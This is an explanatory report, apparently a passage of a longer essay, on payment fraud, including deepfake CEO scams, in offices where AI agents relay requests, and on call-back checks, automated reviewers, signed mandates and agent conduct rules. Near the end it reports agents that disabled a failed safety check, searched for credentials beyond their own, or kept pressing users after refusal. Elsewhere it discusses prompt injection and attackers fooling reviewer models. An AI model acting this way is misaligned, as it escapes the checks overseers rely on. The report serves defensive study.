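The book question worked because the two men had recently talked about something the fraudster didn't know. It might have failed if Vigna had made the recommendation by email and the fraudster had broken into his account. People may have fewer such details to ask about if their agents handle more of their correspondence, though nobody has tested this.

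Lepido's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. All three cases became well known because the sums were enormous or the target's escape made a good story. They show that routine, authority and secrecy can each help a fraud succeed, but they don't show how often each one does.

### Has an AI agent delivered a fraudulent payment request?

No known case from 2025 or 2026 involves a fraudulent payment request delivered through an AI agent or sent by a fraudster posing as one. Firms may have kept such cases private, and the FBI's complaint categories would not identify them.

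In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men in the largest recent case. The men allegedly used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers in a scheme to steal about $129 million from companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Nobody has proved the allegations in court. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that extradition requests for all three are pending.

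Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes the method set out in the indictment. An accounting employee who could approve large transfers would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal. A call would follow in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes their face. The fake executive would then pass the employee to a fake lawyer, who usually used the name of a real lawyer at a well-known firm and eventually told the employee where to send the money.

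Prosecutors say one of the men kept a handwritten script for playing the lawyer. In the script, the employee would ask whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the lawyer would reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet". An employee who heard this would find it awkward to consult a colleague. As in the Arup case, the fraudsters allegedly supplied a false second opinion to reassure anyone who had doubts.

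These frauds did not depend on the victims being used to AI agents, since the callers claimed to be human. The closest case to a request passed on by an agent is an October 2026 invoice fraud, which *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes as aimed at both financial controllers and the agents that read their email.

### Testing the worry against the record

BEC cost victims nearly $3 billion in 2023, when few firms had agents that could send requests. Google and Facebook paid the false supplier a decade earlier. These frauds can evidently succeed without agents first wearing down people's attention. Agents could still make the problem worse, but a successful fraud isn't by itself evidence that they did.

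BEC losses in 2025 were only 3% higher than in 2023, while total losses reported to IC3 rose by about two thirds, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. If agents had already made office staff much easier to fool, BEC losses would probably have risen more. But the figures stop at the end of 2025, before RentAHuman opened and Google announced its "coworker" agents, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of whether agents have this effect.

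A jump in reported losses in 2026 wouldn't prove that delegating to AI agents has made people worse at noticing suspicious requests. AI can help fraudsters send more requests, ask for more money and imitate people better, and more victims may report what happened.

Complaint data can't separate these causes because they don't record people's exposure to agents. The FBI's analysts assign each complaint a crime type and a loss, and complainants can add details such as their age, location and how the money moved. If a clerk who handles fifty requests from agents a day and a clerk who handles none both approved the same false email, their complaints would look identical.

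To test the worry, investigators would need to record several more things about each case:

- whether the request came through an agent, or claimed to
- how many genuine agent requests the recipient had handled in the previous months, and how many of those they had queried
- whether anything struck the recipient as odd before they paid, and what they did about it
- which checks the firm required, and whether anyone skipped them

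They would also need to count the attempts that staff stopped. Suppose a firm with many agents receives 400 false requests and pays 8, while a firm with none receives 100 and pays 4. The firm with agents would file twice as many complaints, although its staff were fooled by a smaller share of the requests (2% instead of 4%).

Some records include failed attempts. The OECD's *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records both the fraudster's use of AI and the question that stopped the call. An entry like this could also include how often the executive dealt with AI agents.

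Investigators should be careful with people's memories of their own suspicions, because someone who has just sent $25.6 million to criminals has a reason to say they had doubts. Firms' logs would be more reliable, because they could show how long a clerk spent on each request and how many requests the clerk questioned in the months before the fraud.

### Call-back checks and dual approval

Stopping a fraudulent payment before it is sent is much better than trying to recover the money. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 fraudulent transfers of all kinds, worth $1.16 billion, and got banks to freeze 58% of the money. Many victims discover the fraud too late for banks to freeze the money.

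In a *call-back check*, staff who receive a request to pay a new or changed account phone the person or supplier before paying. They use a number they already had, never one given in the request. With *dual approval*, a second person must authorise the payment.

A call to the real supplier would very probably have exposed the false accounts in Latvia and Cyprus. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud when they contacted headquarters, but this was a week too late. The Hong Kong government recommends a phone call when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. Staff who call a known number also don't have to recognise a cloned voice.

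The indictment of the three men contains some evidence that a second check helps. In October 2024, according to Brinsa, the group tried to obtain about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. They deceived an employee into authorising the transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost about $2.68 million to the same method. The back office may account for the different outcomes, but the indictment doesn't explain why it stepped in, and the Rhode Island bank may have had a similar check that failed.

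Banks can also catch a fraudulent payment by comparing it with earlier frauds. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account that the fraudsters had used against the Missouri home buyer. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of the earlier complaint. It asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid, and the city's bank recalled the money. Nobody at the city had to notice anything unusual, but the recall depended on an earlier victim having reported the fraud.

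Business email compromise cases show that a second check can stop a fraudulent request after the first person has approved it, but they don't show how much such checks reduce losses. A bank could estimate this by comparing losses among similar business customers with and without a call-back rule, if it also counted the attempts each group stopped.

Dual approval works best when the two people judge the request separately. If each misses half of all frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter get through, compared with half if the second person approves whatever the first has approved. The rate in real offices probably falls between the two, because both people see the same convincing invoice and each may assume the other has checked it. A second approver who handles requests for a whole department could also become complacent sooner than the clerk who approves first.

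A call-back rule depends less on judgement, since it applies to every change of bank details whether or not anyone is suspicious. It is also cheap, at about $7 for a ten-minute call if staff time costs $40 an hour. If a successful fraud costs $123,000, the average in the FBI's complaints, and a call always exposes it, calling saves money if more than about one change in 18,000 is fraudulent. The true average loss may be lower, because victims may not report small losses, but even at a tenth of that figure the calls would pay for themselves at one fraud in 1,800 changes.

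If staff always phoned to confirm a change of bank details, it would matter much less for these requests whether using AI agents had made the clerk less attentive. The clerk would only have to notice that the account was new, and software can detect that by comparing it with the one on file. The rule would not help with requests for confidential files or login codes, which involve no bank account.

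The rule can also fail if a fraudster asks the clerk to update a supplier's phone number a few weeks before asking for the money, so firms need to guard contact details as carefully as account numbers. Staff may also stop calling if they never find a problem, or skip a call because someone claiming to be a director is in a hurry. Brinsa argues that an employee who holds a transfer to check it should be able to count on the company's support, even if the caller really is the boss.

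## How could agents be designed so that an unusual request still gets noticed?

A call-back rule protects bank details, but it does not stop a request to share a confidential file or run a command that deletes a database. A person or a system still has to notice that such a request is wrong. Designers can make this easier by changing how many requests reach people, how the important ones look and what the recipient can verify. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly in short sessions, and no known trial has used office staff who had dealt with agents for months.

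### Ask less often

An agent that seeks approval only for its plan and for actions with serious consequences gives people fewer requests to read, but it is hard to decide when it should stop and ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of saving the user's time. They watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the work. Checking more often leaves fewer steps to search and less work to redo, but it wastes time when the work was fine.

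Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is correct, and the agent will next stop for a check after step j. If every step takes equally long to inspect and to redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction, and r the time for the agent to redo one step. V(k) is the expected time remaining after step k if all later checks come at the best points. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the j with the lowest total.

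Suppose a task has two steps, confirming a result or inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20. This example leaves out the time to explain a correction, because the user has to explain it whenever the check comes. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, checking and redoing steps takes 14.4 seconds on average with a single check at the end, and 16.4 with another check after the first step. If the agent is right only 70% of the time, the extra check reduces the average from 39.3 seconds to 35.7.

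Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task to 229 seconds, from 265 with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It saved the most time when the agent made its mistake early, but took slightly longer than the single check when the mistake came late.

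This is good evidence that well-timed checks save time, but not that people read each request more carefully when they get fewer. The schedule added checks to a system that had only one. Participants also had good reason to look for errors, because six of every seven tasks contained one.

The bigger problem for security is that the model includes only time. If an agent gets a step right 999 times in 1,000 and can redo it in 20 seconds, a two-minute check never saves time. But if the rare error sends $20,000 to a thief, a check that catches 80% of such errors saves $16 on average for about $1.33 of staff time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money and risk to the model, or making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

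Approving a plan in advance seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, also with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions when users supervised them through plans, but users did not get correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

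An agent that asks people less often also needs software that can detect consequential actions. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the problem was visible only in the file's history, so their monitoring software traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the agent had asked only about actions the software flagged, about one in nine violations would have gone unseen.

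Another approach is to let users decide in advance what the agent should ask about. Yan found that this reduced the number of prompts, but people then approved more of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 required the agent to ask each time, which postponed the decision. The few "never" rules did better, stopping 31 unrequested actions without anybody having to notice them, while "allow" rules let 15 through.

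### Give routine checks to software

Anthropic's automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%, sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A quick check flags anything doubtful for a slower check to examine. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

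In results published in March 2026, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It could also be higher than the sample suggests, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

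In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the clerk can easily recognise a large payment but still has to work out whether anyone authorised it.

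Anthropic has since worked with the safety company Apollo Research to strengthen the reviewer, whose miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

#### Does filtering make the remaining cases harder to catch?

Sawyer and Hancock's prevalence paradox could apply here too. Whether it does depends on which requests the person still sees.

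Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. At Anthropic's published rates, the reviewer would flag about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones. About one in six flagged actions would be harmful, which is often enough to hold a person's attention. The other 9,952 actions would include about two harmful ones, or one in roughly 5,900, so asking someone to read those as well would be close to useless.

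Even if people stopped catching any harmful actions themselves, the filter would let through only 17% of them, so it would make things worse only for someone who had been catching more than 83% without it. Some careful people may catch that many, but the average catch rates in the tests of permission prompts were not close to 83%.

In Yan's study, one group of participants had an automated reviewer that approved 8 harmless actions and left 10 for them to decide, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. Overreach made up 70% of the actions they saw, compared with 39% for people who decided on every action. Yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach, against 40.3% in the other group. If people missed overreach mainly because it was rare, the first group should have caught more of it. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that filtering out the harmless requests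 made people more alert.

#### Can attackers fool the reviewer?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that human judgement is indispensable. Of the 21 agent products it examined, 15 asked users to approve actions as they arose, and none relied on software to infer what the user intended. That last finding may already be out of date, because Anthropic's reviewer compares actions with what the user asked for. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer as the first deployed permission system for coding agents.

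Wang and colleagues' more lasting objection is that an attacker who can manipulate an agent may also be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding outside material from the reviewer. That wouldn't work for the clerk's inbox, because the reviewer would have to judge the fraudster's email itself. It would be safer to have software make a narrow check, such as whether an account number matches the one on file, because that doesn't require AI and a persuasive email can't change the result.

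Some researchers want software to learn what each user would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from 205 people's decisions about data sharing. It predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. Such a model could spare people many prompts. But if people had been approving requests out of habit, as some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did, the model would learn to approve the same kinds of requests, and would do so faster than they could.

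### Make consequential requests look and work differently

Changing how a warning looks can slow habituation. In the three-week field test by Vance and colleagues, students downloaded and ranked three apps on each of 15 weekdays, using an online app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on the list.

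The message always looked the same to 55 students, while the other 47 saw it change among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the group with the fixed design refused 55%, and the group with the changing designs refused 76%.

Ignorance probably doesn't explain the decline. After the three weeks, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for the safe ones, even though they had approved the risky ones more and more often. This suggests that reminding the clerk what fraud looks like would do little to stop habituation.

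The changing designs only slowed the decline. More than a third of the messages contained a risky permission, so the test can't show whether variety would help with something as rare as fraud. Also, 32 of the original 134 students dropped out within the first week or so, which may have left a more conscientious group.

Varying the look of permission prompts also has a security drawback, because people who see a different design every day have less reason to distrust an unfamiliar one and could mistake a fraudster's imitation for a real prompt.

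Another approach, which Vance and colleagues did not test, is to reserve a special look for consequential requests. In their field test, the harmless messages changed too, so users could not judge risk from a new design. A red border that appeared only on dangerous requests would indicate risk, but only while it stayed rare. If a tenth of all requests had one, people would soon get used to it.

The content of the prompt also matters. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action, since their participants cared about this when deciding. A plain description such as "Delete 4,000 files permanently" is easier to judge than a line of code.

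Requiring the clerk to respond differently is probably more useful than using a different colour. In the 2025 experiments on notifications, habituation carried over less to warnings that required a different response. A firm could require staff to enter every change of bank details in a separate form inside the payment system. The form would show the old and new numbers side by side, and the clerk would type in some digits the supplier reads out over the phone. An email couldn't imitate this, because approving it wouldn't change the account. The extra minutes would be easy to justify for bank details but not for moving an invoice to another cost centre.

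### Let recipients verify the sender and the authority

A *digital signature* lets software check where a message came from. The sender keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. The sender signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. If somebody later changes even one digit of an account number in the message, the check fails.

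Standards for applying this to agents are still under development. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its sign-in standards, set up a working group in April on how agents should prove who they are. It is also developing specifications for payments by agents, based partly on Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout and offer few ways to prove what an absent person agreed to.

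AP2 deals with this through *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, works alongside a separate standard for the shopping itself. One of these is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how the signatures fit together. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent and the shop settle what the user will buy and on what terms. The shop signs those terms.
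2. The user approves them, and the user's shopping platform produces a signed *checkout mandate*. This contains the full terms and the shop's signature, so neither side can alter them later without the check failing.
3. The platform also produces a linked *payment mandate*, which authorises the payment for that purchase.
4. The businesses involved verify the mandates before they complete the sale, and the purchase and the payment each get a receipt.
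5. If someone disputes the purchase, the mandates serve as evidence of what each side agreed to.

The user doesn't have to be present. According to PayPal's description of an earlier version, a user could approve conditions in advance, such as a budget, a type of product or a time limit, and the agent could then buy anything that met them.

A mandate can't prove that the user read what they approved, because someone who approves by reflex produces the same signature as someone who studies every line. That signature may later make it harder for the user to dispute the purchase. A mandate also can't prove that a thief hasn't taken over the user's device. If the mandate's conditions are broad, an attacker can manipulate the agent into buying the wrong thing under a valid mandate.

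A signature also can't show that a business is the one the buyer had in mind. The Latvian company in the Google and Facebook fraud could have truthfully signed its messages as Quanta Computer. To detect the fraud, the recipient's software would have had to compare the Latvian company's key with the one the real supplier had used before.

AP2 would do little for the clerk at present. Its first version covers payments such as those by credit and debit card, and bank transfers are only planned. Changing a supplier's details also isn't a purchase. The clerk would gain more from a simple digital signature on every message from a colleague's agent, since a fraudster posing as that agent couldn't produce one.

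Signatures would work only once nearly every genuine agent had one. If a clerk received 10,000 genuine requests a year and 5% were unsigned, the clerk would see 500 harmless unsigned requests and soon stop worrying about them. Firms can add signatures to their own agents fairly quickly, but not to all their suppliers' agents. Signatures might also make people complacent, because a "verified" mark looks like a reason to approve a request even though it only identifies the sender.

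### Give agents rules of conduct

Developers could also make genuine agents behave in ways that are hard to confuse with fraud. Four rules would cover many of the warning signs that agents are weakening:

- Name the principal and explain what they asked for.
- Give the reason for any deadline, but never press the recipient to hurry past a check or keep a request secret.
- Never ask for a password or login code. If the agent needs access, it should direct the user to sign in on the service's own page.
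- Offer a way to confirm the request without going through the agent, such as finding the colleague in the staff directory.

These rules would make fraud easier to recognise, even though fraudsters won't obey them, because the rules would change what genuine requests look like. In the earlier example, a clerk who queries every urgent request makes about 334 queries for each fraud caught when 20% of genuine requests are urgent. If agents follow the rules and that share falls to 0.1%, the clerk makes fewer than three queries per fraud caught.

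Fraudsters would then have to either press the clerk, which would stand out, or give the clerk time to think. Many would give the clerk time, and the firm could no longer detect them by their urgency. But the firm would still benefit, because people are more likely to phone to check when they aren't under pressure.

No known study has tested whether such rules help recipients notice fraud, and it is unclear how well agents would follow them. Anthropic tells its coding agent not to look for ways around a block. Yet the company's log of past incidents includes an agent that failed a safety check and tried again with the check turned off, and another that searched for login credentials when its own didn't work. Salerno and colleagues note that users can feel betrayed when an agent keeps pushing for something they believe they already refused.

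The rules also have to be nearly universal. If one popular agent nagged people about deadlines, urgent requests would become normal again for everybody who dealt with it. Some genuine business is secret or urgent, such as an acquisition or a payment that stops a factory from closing. The person responsible should make those requests personally, which takes a little time but keeps such requests unusual for agents.

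The rule about a separate route can fail because a fraudster can offer one too, as the Arup case showed. An agent should therefore point the user to the directory instead of supplying a number itself.

### Keep people in practice

A firm could test its staff by having agents send them fake harmful requests, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The tests would show who misses such requests. Staff would also see them more often, which could help them notice real ones.

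In theory, regular tests could make a clerk much more likely to catch a fraud. Suppose a clerk with a d′ of 2 handles 10,000 requests a year, one of them fraudulent, and treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a needless query. The clerk's best criterion would catch that fraud only about 10% of the time. If the firm adds one test a week, and the clerk cares as much about missing a test as about missing a fraud, the chance rises to about 75%. But the clerk would also query about 900 genuine requests a year instead of about 5. At $7 a call, that would cost around $6,300, which is worth paying to avoid a likely loss of $123,000 but not a loss of a few hundred dollars.

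The evidence on phishing training is much less encouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health were sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months. Some employees who fell for one received training on the spot, while a control group received none. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no significant difference.

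The trial is strong evidence against relying on this kind of training, since it was large, randomised and done at work. It is weaker evidence against planted tests, because the control group also received the fake emails. To find out whether the tests kept people alert, the researchers would have needed a group that got no fake emails until the end.

Airport tests also differ from phishing exercises in ways that may matter. In Latscha and colleagues' two years of records, each screener saw an average of 433 test images, or about four a week, while the hospital's employees received ten emails in eight months. Screeners also learn immediately whether they found the threat, and finding threats is their job, whereas the hospital staff, like the clerk, were busy with other work. Still, nobody has shown that the airport tests would work on office staff.

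If staff learn that strange messages from agents are usually planted tests, they may report them just to pass, or ignore them because no real money is at stake. The firm should tell people promptly when they catch a test, because otherwise most of their feedback will still come from colleagues annoyed by needless queries.

Reminders are easier to add. The telephone message that helped Mackworth's participants came only once, in the middle of a tedious task. People would soon stop reading a reminder that appeared above every email. One that appeared only when somebody was about to change an account number would be rarer and more relevant, although no known trial has tested this with agents' requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms also teach people to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them between tasks and preserve the skills they need to judge an agent's work. The proposals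 are reasonable, but the paper does not test them.

### One false request from start to finish

Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and writes to a firm from the supplier's real address. The thief politely explains that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account for next month's invoice. The firm's AI purchasing agent reads the email and asks a clerk to update the supplier's record.

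Signed identities don't help here, because the firm's own agent did send the request. If the thief had posed as the agent, the clerk's software could have rejected the message for lacking a valid signature. A payment mandate doesn't help either, since nobody is buying anything yet.

The agent doesn't press for speed or secrecy, so nothing in its conduct looks suspicious. But the rule about naming the principal helps somewhat, because the agent has to state that the change comes from an outside email and that nobody at the firm asked for it. A summary that read only "supplier details updated" would have left out both facts.

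An automated reviewer that judged the email by its tone would probably let it through. Software that compares account numbers would detect the change, unless the thief asked the firm to register a "new" supplier with no earlier account to compare. Because other software handles routine requests, this is one of perhaps four consequential requests the clerk sees that day, rather than the last of forty-one requests of all kinds.

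The clerk then opens the special form, which shows both account numbers and the supplier's phone number from the firm's records. The system holds all payments to the new account until the clerk types in the digits the supplier reads out. Like any call-back check, this fails if staff skip the call or if the thief has already had the phone number changed, so the form should also show when that number last changed.

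Suppose, for illustration, that the software sends 95% of false changes to the form, the clerk makes the call 90% of the time, and the call exposes the fraud 95% of the time. The firm would stop about 81% of these frauds. Skipped calls would account for about half of the frauds that succeeded, and the rest would bypass the form or go undetected during the call. This firm would gain most by removing the option to skip the call, or by testing clerks with fake changes of bank details to see whether they make it.
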